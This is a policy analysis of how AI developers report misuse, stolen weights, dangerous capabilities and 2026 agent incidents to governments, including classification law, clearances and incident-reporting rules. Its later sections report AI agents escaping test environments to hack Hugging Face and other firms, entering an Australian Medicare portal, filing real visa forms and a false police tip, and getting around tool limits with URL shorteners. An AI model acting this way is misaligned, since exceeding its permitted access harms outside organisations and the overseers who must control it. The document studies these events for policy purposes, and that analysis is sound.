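A misuse report lets a developer show that it is watching for criminals and can stop them, so the developer has a reason to report often and describe the attacker in detail. It has less reason to say how long the attacker went unnoticed or how many similar accounts it missed, and it can't report a campaign it never detected. Governments should therefore ask when the misuse began and which safeguard failed. They also shouldn't assume that a developer with many reports has the least safe model, since it may be looking harder for misuse.

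A developer that reports a theft admits that it could not protect its most valuable property, and may invite lawsuits or stricter security rules. Its first report is therefore likely to be late, short and heavily edited by lawyers, particularly when it has no suspect. Legal protection for the report would help, as would a rule that lets the company correct its first report without penalty. But a government can't rely on voluntary reports alone to learn about thefts. It also needs intelligence on the likely thieves, and cloud providers that know whom to call when they see an unusual transfer.

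A developer that reports distillation can present itself as the victim of a foreign competitor. Its report can support restrictions on that competitor's products or access to chips, and Anthropic argued in February 2026 that distillation strengthened the case for export controls. Free riding is less of a problem because a developer gains from telling the government what a rival did. Officials can expect plenty of detail about accounts and methods, but they should be more careful with the developer's estimate of the harm and its claim about which company was responsible. They could ask every developer for the same information, such as the number of requests, the dates and the evidence linking each account to a company, and compare it with their own intelligence before accusing anyone.

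## Reports of dangerous capabilities and the problem of classified information

When a developer finds a dangerous capability in its own model, no incident has occurred yet and, unlike a developer reporting distillation, it has no culprit to name. It has to describe a risk of unknown size, perhaps from tests that only a few of its staff have seen. An early report may turn out to be wrong, but by the time the developer is certain, it may have planned a launch around the model.

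Passing on the finding is also hazardous, because even a report that leaves out the method reveals to other researchers that something is possible and where to look. Chainguard needed only a hint and one night with a frontier model to find the PHP flaw.

A government that receives a report of a dangerous capability may restrict the product, or it may want to keep the finding secret for its own use, as governments sometimes do with software flaws. In the United States, secrecy law often prevents the officials best able to assess such a finding from telling the company what they know.

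### What the government can classify

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets the main US rules for classifying information. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can make the original decision to classify something. They must be able to describe the harm to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Other officials who reuse classified material keep its existing classification. For example, the DHS Office of Inspector General reported that when CISA's analysts took sections from classified indicators, they gave the new indicator the same marking as its source.

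The subject also has to fall within the order's categories, which include cryptology, intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction and scientific matters related to national security. For an AI company, the most important condition is that the government must own or control the information, or the information must have been produced by or for the government. A developer's own research on its own servers normally meets none of these tests, so officials can't classify it just because they consider it dangerous. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security.

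Officials can classify a report if the developer ran the tests under a government contract, or if an agency's specialists added information from secret sources. The company may then need permission to discuss part of its own finding. An agency can also classify its analysis of a report that a company sent voluntarily, though this wouldn't normally stop the company from discussing what it already knew.

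Two older laws reach further into private work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency advises that publication would harm national security, even if the inventor never took government money. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation, but can go to prison for disclosing the invention. Several thousand orders are in force. In 1978, at the NSA's urging, the office issued orders against a university researcher's encryption device and a private group's voice scrambler, then withdrew both within months after the inventors protested publicly. The act matters little for capability discoveries because it applies only to patent applications. A developer can choose not to apply, and a newly found weakness in mathematics probably isn't patentable.

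The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is much broader within its subject. It treats information about nuclear weapon design and the production of weapon materials as "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this "born secret". If a model derived part of a weapon design from public material, the output could be Restricted Data before any official had seen it. It is uncertain how far the courts would enforce this against a private company. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material, and no higher court ruled on it. Biology and computer security have no equivalent rule.

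Export controls can also make reporting risky. Hersman, a GovAI researcher who once ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, points out in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that a lab can face civil penalties and criminal liability for transmitting controlled findings about weapons, so staying silent may be safer. This is a perverse result for the most serious findings, and a developer can avoid it only if it knows in advance who may receive such a report and by what route.

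### Clearances and extracts

A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor anyone seeking a US security clearance and show that they need access. Investigators then look into the person's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and other matters. Those who pass sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life, and they may still see only what their work requires. Clearance holders must be US citizens, with rare exceptions, which rules out many researchers at frontier developers.

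A company also needs a facility clearance before it can keep classified material, and this again requires a sponsor. Its senior managers must be eligible for clearances themselves, and it must disclose any foreign ownership and limit the owners' influence. It must also appoint security staff and maintain approved storage. The most sensitive intelligence requires a specially built room and separate computers. Testing a frontier model against classified information is harder still, because the model has to run on a classified system large enough for it.

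Agencies can avoid some of this by writing an extract. A secret report may have a dividing line, the "tear line", with a less sensitive version below it. In a hypothetical case, the full report might name a source who has learned that a particular hacking group has recruited a cloud company employee and plans to copy a developer's weights next week. The extract might say only that developers should check this week for unusual transfers by cloud contractors. The agency that collected the information must approve the wording, and the writer must consider whether a reader could identify the source from it.

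The extract in this example would help because the recipient would know what to do. But the recipient couldn't judge how reliable the source is, or notice if the report is wrong about how the company's systems work. Asking for an extract after an emergency has begun adds another delay, so it is better to write the extract at the same time as the secret report.

In one encouraging example, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has tested since 2024 whether Anthropic's Claude reveals dangerous nuclear information. The agency later gave Anthropic's technical staff a list of warning signs they could use, and together the agency and the company built a filter to detect worrying conversations. This allowed the company to improve its safeguards without learning how a weapon works.

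Ordinary threat sharing has gone less well. In the joint report of December 2025, the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General recorded that the Commerce and Justice Departments could not use indicators from classified sources to protect their unclassified systems, because they had no way to transfer the data to those systems. The Treasury said that threat information from other agencies was typically classified, which greatly reduced its practical value, and that declassified versions often lacked context. Parts of the Pentagon sometimes waited weeks for enough detail to act. These departments have cleared staff and secure networks, so a private company would probably have more trouble getting threat information it could use.

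The number of clearances is a poor guide to how much companies learn. The DHS Office of Inspector General counted 1,819 active clearances for people in the private sector in 2023 and 1,991 in 2024. Over the same period, the number of classified indicators and defensive measures that CISA shared with a small number of infrastructure companies fell from 2,315 to zero. CISA had decided that the successes of classified indicators didn't justify the technology and staff they required. The figures don't cover secret briefings, which some of the cleared people may have attended. CISA officials said they had enough cleared contacts.

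Clearances also have to be replaced constantly. The 2024 total included 396 new ones, so if all of those were still active, about 224 of the previous year's, or roughly one in eight, must have ended. AI researchers change employers often, and a developer could easily find in an emergency that its only cleared engineer had left. The FBI can grant short-term access more quickly after an abbreviated background check, but its regular programme is small. It authorised 12 clearances for sharing cyber threat information in 2023 and started 19 in 2024, seven of which were still under investigation when the inspectors reported.

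An employee with a security clearance can hear why officials are worried and tell them if they have misunderstood the technology. This is valuable when a government has secret evidence about who is trying to obtain a capability. But the employee can't repeat the details to an uncleared engineer who has to fix the problem, or to a board that wants to know why it should postpone a launch. Hersman suggests a small core of cleared experts, with one-time briefings for some others and extracts for everyone else. At least one member of the core should have the authority to stop a release, since colleagues may have to act without hearing the reasons.

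### CAISI's testing agreements

Testing agreements let a government discover a capability itself, so it depends less on the developer's report. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That November and December, the institute and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests of a Claude model and OpenAI's o1. CAISI extended its agreements to five developers in May 2026.

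A 2025 case shows how quickly this can work. CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user, and told the company about two security flaws that an attacker could have combined to take control of a session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, and described the exchange publicly that September. The two sides already had an agreement and technical staff who knew one another, and the problem had an obvious remedy.

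A dangerous capability may have no such remedy. The developer can block certain requests or limit who uses the model, but the capability remains in the weights. The 2024 announcement promised research and feedback on safety, but did not say what the government would do if a test found something alarming, or which other agencies would be told. The agreements are also voluntary, and the government learns little from pre-release access about a system that a company uses only internally.

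Even so, regular testing should make concealment harder. If a developer expects CAISI to find a capability within weeks, it loses little secrecy by reporting it first. This depends on CAISI having enough staff, which was doubtful by autumn 2026.

### The Mythos intervention

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Mythos was too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected defenders controlled access through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. It also produced Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards.

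On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to take both models down. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, meaning that it got past the safeguards for only some kinds of request. The two sides reached an agreement, and Anthropic restored access on 30 June. Hersman describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which government and industry invented rules as they went, without a shared set of facts.

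The argument for intervening is that Anthropic itself had judged the underlying model hazardous, and someone had now shown that its safeguards could fail. If officials thought that others would soon widen the jailbreak, waiting for proof would have been dangerous. Anthropic argues that every model has some jailbreaks, so a single narrow one can't justify withdrawing a product. Which side was right depends on what the jailbreak allowed and how easily others could find it. Hersman's article doesn't settle either point. It reports Anthropic's objection but gives little of the government's reasoning. Hersman thinks the government's use of its power seemed punitive and arbitrary.

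The takedown also harmed security. It covered Mythos as well as Fable, so defenders in Project Glasswing presumably lost their tool for 18 days, while attackers kept any other models they were using.

The effect on future reporting depends on who told the government about the jailbreak, which Hersman doesn't say. If Anthropic did, other developers will conclude that they can lose a product by reporting a problem. If officials found it themselves or heard of it from an outside researcher, developers may instead see a reason to report early, since an early report with a proposed fix might have led to a milder response. Anthropic had had a testing agreement with CAISI for almost two years by then, and the center had extended such agreements to other developers only the month before. The government's access to models under these agreements evidently did not settle who could order a model offline,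 or on what evidence.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

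The table shows what is known about who learned what.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Not published | Anthropic and OpenAI find the weaknesses and tell the US government |
| October | Anthropic puts AI cryptography research on hold at the NSA's request |
| November | Google largely stops its own research, also at the NSA's request |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes unrelated research on newer cryptographic standards |
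| 2 December | Three US agencies reveal that AI companies have disclosed discoveries |
| 3 December | Britain's cyber agency says it learned of the discovery through classified channels |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that the findings are theirs |

The dates of the pauses come from anonymous sources cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). OpenAI also paused such work. If the NSA made its first request because of these findings, it knew about them at least a month before the public did. The two companies did not name the agency that received their first reports.

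The first public warnings were confusing. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand a future quantum computer. It called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The statements are compatible if the danger is serious but slow to arrive, but this was unclear to many readers. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists eight companies that backed the call to migrate: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft,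 OpenAI and Oracle.

Anthropic's unrelated paper, published two days before the warning, made matters worse because people assumed the two were connected. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordinated statements of 5 December as an effort to avoid repeating this chaotic week. Comparing the company's and the agencies' publication schedules, an ordinary job for a standing channel, could have prevented some of the confusion.

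Britain learned of the discovery through its intelligence relationship with the United States. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the British cyber agency NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He referred them to the NSA for questions about who had made it and why the details were secret (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not say when the NCSC had learned of it. Confirmation from a second government was useful because the public had no other way to check the claim.

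Defenders in the two countries also drew different conclusions about urgency. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though it stressed that the date was not optional. Britain may have good reasons for this, such as the time needed to replace old equipment safely. But a hospital or bank can't judge which date fits its own risk without knowing more about the weakness.

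### Secrecy and its costs

The strongest reason for secrecy in this case is that defenders could act without the details. The companies say the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, so an organisation can protect itself by moving to them. Publishing the method would have helped attackers immediately, while replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. CERTs keep software flaws secret for the same reason, but their embargoes normally end within weeks or months.

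Critics accept that some details should stay private but think the government withheld too much. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST, which is responsible for civilian cryptographic standards, issued only a brief statement on 3 December. The statement named no algorithms and seemed to express confidence only about Anthropic's published research, not its private discoveries. Without clear information, experts posted guesses and second-hand reports. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and break important systems. He wants officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to represent the government.

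Briefing more people would create more possible leaks, as the PHP team found when nearly 100 vendors knew its secret. A few respected cryptographers could still confirm how urgent the problem was and correct false rumours without explaining the method. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Their silence could therefore mean either that the public warning is adequate or that they aren't allowed to improve on it.

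Limited warnings can also reveal more than intended. Outside experts studied the NSA's guidance to infer the hidden discovery from the methods the agency told operators to remove. Officials could reduce such clues by giving broader advice, but then users would know less about what to fix first. This problem would probably be worse for a biological finding. A company that makes DNA to order might need a list of what to watch for, and an attacker might learn from that list what to make.

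Secrecy lasts only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, and neither has said publicly whether they were the same ones. Some estimates in the Geo News report put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If a foreign developer can repeat the work within months, secrecy mainly gives defenders time to prepare, and a government wastes that time if it tells too few of them. Rival developers need a warning too, because their models may have the same ability and weaker safeguards. The NSA's requests reached at least three developers, but a company asked to stop work doesn't necessarily learn what to protect against.

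The NSA both protects sensitive US networks and breaks other countries' codes, which makes this harder for outsiders to judge. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question only people with access to secret information can answer. The NSA's public advice to replace the affected methods counts against the suspicion that it wanted them to stay in use so that it could exploit them. But an agency that hears of a weakness first can still exploit it in the months or years before everyone has switched to new methods. Foreign governments outside the NSA's circle of close partners will probably assume that it does.

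### Will a report lead to restrictions?

Developers now have a concrete reason to fear that it will. The NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limiting what commercial users can do, and getting a "first look" at significant findings, according to Geo News. It has shown the companies its proposals, but it is not known whether they would be binding or which agency would enforce them. Clearance rules have rarely applied to theoretical science, and the executive order gives the government no obvious power to classify research that a company does independently. The government may therefore depend on voluntary cooperation, new legislation or export controls.

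One of the report's sources said the pause had set Anthropic's work back nearly two months. Officials may also classify some foreign cryptographers' results and then forbid those cryptographers to read them. A researcher who expected this might leave before finding anything, publish early or avoid the subject. Soghoian argues that foreign companies would carry on regardless and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". By contrast, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results. His view carries some weight because the restrictions affect his own company, although rules that bind all American developers equally would hurt OpenAI less than rules that bind it alone.

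Google also stopped its research, although it did not join the 5 December statement as a discoverer. This weakens the evidence that reporting itself brought on the pause. Staying silent may have offered little protection once officials became worried about the whole field. This reduces the penalty for being the first to report. But it also means one company's report can harm its competitors, who may have an interest in an unspoken agreement that nobody reports too much.

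Hersman replies that improvisation is the main problem, and that an agreed process would replace it with routine contact, legal protection and a ban on using shared data to punish the company that supplied it. She wants a permanent AI threat fusion center to run the process. Her argument about timing is persuasive, because a company can plan for a review before launch much more easily than for an order to withdraw a product that customers already use.

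Predictability alone may not make reporting worthwhile for a developer. Suppose, for illustration, that a forced takedown after launch would cost the developer 10, and that it sees a 30% chance of the government discovering the capability without a report. Silence then has an expected cost of 3. If reporting would lead to restrictions costing either 1 or 9, with equal chances, its expected cost is 5, so a developer that cares only about expected cost stays silent. It would also stay silent if the restrictions always cost 5, even though the process would then be predictable. Limiting the cost of restrictions to 2 would make reporting the better choice. If the expected cost of reporting stayed at 5, better testing could have the same effect by raising the chance of discovery above 50%.

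A time limit on reviews would therefore help more than a promise of consultation. A rule requiring the government to explain its reasons for a restriction to at least one cleared employee, and to reconsider the restriction after a fixed period, would also help more than such a promise. The government would need an exception for findings that remain dangerous, and no company could expect permission to publish a working attack simply because a deadline had passed.

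Getting the government to accept limits on itself is harder. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary accord Trump and six AI companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. When the cryptographic findings became public, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force, cited the accord to remind developers of their commitment to act responsibly. Developers would have more reason to report if they could hold the government to commitments of its own.

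## How the first AI incident reports reached governments

In 2026 several AI models in training or testing acted on real companies' and governments' systems that they were supposed to leave alone. Their developers then had to decide whom to tell and how soon, apparently without an agreed contact to notify. The dates of these incidents are the most direct evidence so far of how AI developers report after something has gone wrong. In three of the cases below the affected party was a government body, so one notice informed both the affected party and a government.

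| Incident (2026) | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | July | Each company noticed part of it | By 21 July | Unclear; White House monitoring by 23 July | 21 July, after Hugging Face's own announcement | Direct contact between the companies |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Same notice | 23 September, by the prime minister | Email to a public inbox |
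| Google's Gemini and three companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | After nearly two months, when a newspaper asked | Unclear |
| Anthropic models and three companies | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | None mentioned | 30 July | Direct contact |
| Anthropic model's visa applications | May and August | Unclear | 8 October | Same notice | 9 October | Direct notice and a White House briefing |
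| Anthropic model's false police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | Same notice | 9 October | Direct notice and a White House briefing |

### Hugging Face and the searches that followed

In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced a security incident, and about a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI said its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI had noticed unexpected behaviour and investigated, but it found out almost by accident that it was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which reconstructs the events from a conference talk by OpenAI, the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned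 that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

It is unclear when OpenAI first told US officials about the incident, or which officials it told. The White House was monitoring the incident two days after the announcement, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

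OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on Thursday 23 July. By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had got into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic notified the three organisations the following Monday, though it initially reached only two, and neither had noticed anything. It published its account that Thursday. The account describes notices to the organisations, to the company that helped run the tests and to a software registry, but it mentions no report to a government.

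In August, while preparing records that METR, an independent evaluator, had requested, Anthropic staff found a set of test runs that the first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records.

The case involving Google's Gemini is the least documented. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that the model hacked three companies during a test that an outside lab was running, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google may have told the three companies or a government much earlier, but the date of its public disclosure doesn't show whether it did.

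### OpenAI's email to Australia

OpenAI also searched its old records after the Hugging Face incident, and found that one of its agents had got into a portal for Australian Medicare statistics. The agent had been researching medical spending and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

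OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. The team wrote that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, and it offered the agency a briefing.

The message went to a public address for reporting security problems, an inbox that staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived. The following Monday they began checking whether the security flaw it described was real, and they confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. OpenAI had not written to the agency's operations centre, which worked around the clock. The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

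According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, twelve days after the offer of a briefing. The summary also reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month. Marles said Altman did not mention the incident, which suggests that high-level meetings are a poor substitute for a contact whose job is to receive reports.

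OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. It later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A two-stage rule like the one in NIS2 would address this mistake. OpenAI's description of the event may also have slowed the response. Its email reported a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff treated it as one, spending their first working day establishing that it existed. If OpenAI had begun by saying that an AI agent had already been inside a government system, the notice might have reached senior officials faster.

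The two sides had no agreement on publicity either. The documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. In the end, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it at the United Nations on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry and promised immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*.

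### Anthropic's October notices

The visa applications began when a practice version of a government form failed to load and the model used the real one. It filed one application in May and 19 in August. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), Anthropic told the State Department about the applications on 8 October. No official had processed any of the applications. More than four months passed between the first application and the notice, but the date Anthropic detected the problem is not public, so it is unclear how much of that time passed before the company knew.

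The false police tip came from a model that Anthropic had asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. After Anthropic notified them, the police found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The late notice did no harm, though Anthropic could not have known that in advance.

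Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared the day after the State Department heard about the incidents. In it, Anthropic says it briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. Anthropic left out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail about each case for the same reason. This is a good argument for a private channel, which could carry the names and details that a public report has to omit.

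### Three kinds of delay

A late report can result from three delays. The developer may take a long time to notice the event, it may wait before telling anyone, or the recipient may be slow to act. Hoefer similarly distinguishes at least three time intervals in the case of the police tip. The table shows each delay separately for the incidents with enough dates.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to useful action |
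|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 4 days, when repairs were under way |
| Anthropic's first three companies | Three to four months for the earliest | 3 days | Unclear |
| False police tip | About ten weeks | One to two weeks | No action needed |

A standing channel could have shortened the second and third delays in the Medicare case. With a 72-hour deadline from discovery, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by about 15 August instead of 10 September, and a named contact could have sent the message straight to the operations centre. But Australia would still have been unaware of the incident for up to 54 days, because OpenAI hadn't discovered it yet.

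Only better monitoring by the developer can reliably shorten the first delay. Both companies had tools that might have helped but were not using them in the tests. OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face says the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Anthropic says watching its test logs in real time would have revealed its incidents sooner. Developers often switch off safeguards during tests to measure what a model can do, but they can still monitor the model while the safeguards are off.

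A channel can help with detection indirectly, because a warning from one company gives others a reason to look. Anthropic found its first three incidents within three days of OpenAI's announcement, after missing the earliest for at least 85 days. If Anthropic had received a private warning in June, it might have found some of them then. This benefit is separate from that of telling the victim. A channel that connected each developer only to its government would not provide it unless officials passed the warning on to other developers.

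These cases are a biased sample, because nobody can count the incidents that developers missed or kept quiet. As with misuse reports, Anthropic's longer list may mean only that it looked harder. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, note that outside researchers have identified further incidents that they allege involved OpenAI-linked agents. Most detection dates also come from the companies, and a developer accused of delay has an interest in saying it discovered the problem late.

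### What the law required

Merken and Scarcella found no general US duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. All 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data, but most of the reported incidents exposed no such data. Federal securities rules apply only to public companies, and only to incidents that matter to investors. State and European laws on AI come closer to imposing such a duty.

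| Rule | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
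| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Fischer and Presta conclude that none of these escapes has clearly met the states' threshold. California does not seem to have explained its view of the Hugging Face incident publicly, but the definition in SB 53 makes the result unsurprising. It covers four kinds of event:

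- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

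Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, which rules out the first three. The fourth is closer, because the models did get around OpenAI's controls and the test was meant to measure hacking ability rather than deception. But a regulator would still have to show that the models used deception and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a company's lawyers could reasonably advise that no report was due.

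If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's most dangerous model, the developer would have nothing to report under the first item until someone was injured. The Friday evening call about copied weights is probably the most urgent message a standing channel would carry, but the main US state law on AI incidents doesn't cover it unless another part of the definition applies.

New York and Illinois shorten the deadline but keep this threshold, so they would get the same few reports sooner. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law also gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting and lacks a common standard for describing an incident. They would base the rules on a system's autonomy, where people use it and which tools it can reach, as well as its training cost. They are also concerned about models with public weights. The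 original developer can't see what happens on other people's computers, so it can't report incidents there. A channel limited to frontier developers would miss those incidents too.

### Why the EU opened an investigation

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful general-purpose models. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear what the report lacked.

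It is also uncertain whether OpenAI had to report at all. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face incident arguably caused none of these. The European Commission says cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. Herbosch thinks the law did require this report.

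The code of practice is clearer, giving signatories, including OpenAI, five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when they learn their model was involved. That starting point suits a case like Hugging Face, where the victim knew about the attack before the developer knew it was responsible. But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused.

This case is weak evidence that reporting an incident invites an investigation, though developers could draw that conclusion. The incident was already public, and the AI Office would surely have asked questions if OpenAI had stayed silent. But a developer that reports an incident nobody else has noticed would be giving the regulator its first reason to look, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine such companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Investigating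 an inadequate report may be justified, but the AI Office could make developers less reluctant to report by publishing what an adequate first report contains.

### Control incidents and near-misses

Unlike these laws, the US federal guidance of 16 October defines an incident mainly by what the AI agent did. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that the AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. An event can be both, as the Hugging Face incident was, but the visa applications look like a control incident only. The agencies' other examples include unauthorised financial transactions and moving physical machinery without permission.

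This definition would cover most of the events of 2026 whether or not anyone was hurt, but developers could still dispute particular cases because it requires the agent to have taken "uninstructed" actions. In Anthropic's first three incidents, the company had told its models to attack a simulated target and wrongly told them they had no internet access. Anthropic describes these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. They probably qualify, because the agencies mention agents taking advantage of human configuration errors, but a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that its model had followed instructions.

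Events at OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident show why reports of near-misses might matter. Since May, agents had been using an internal software service to leave one another messages, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such warnings. Some of this activity would already count as a control incident under the federal definition, which does not require anyone outside the company to be affected.

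A duty to report near-misses might not have prevented what followed, because a company can't report a warning its staff don't recognise. The stronger argument for the duty is that a written trigger would have made someone at OpenAI assess the events of May and early July together. Other developers could also have checked whether their own agents were doing something similar.

The Frontier Model Forum's concern about volume applies to a definition this broad. Anthropic's October report includes cases in which Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits on a tool. These might count as control incidents were it not for the word "significant". The guidance tells companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and lists a common severity scale as future work. Until one exists, two companies could both follow the guidance and still treat identical events differently.

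Three of the ten voluntary practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer adds that the guidance provides ways to report incidents and near-misses to all three agencies. It also asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the causes. Those records would help investigators more than a quick email, but a company would need days or weeks to produce them.

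### Washington's demand

By contrast, a week earlier, on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force had called immediate disclosure "not optional" (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). Aydogan, citing Axios, reports that the task force presented disclosure as a national security obligation.

The statement specified no penalties and identified no legal basis for making silence unlawful. The White House accord of September doesn't obviously provide one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Trump has called it "morally binding". The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account cited by Stan. Members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity,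 and control of and accountability for models.

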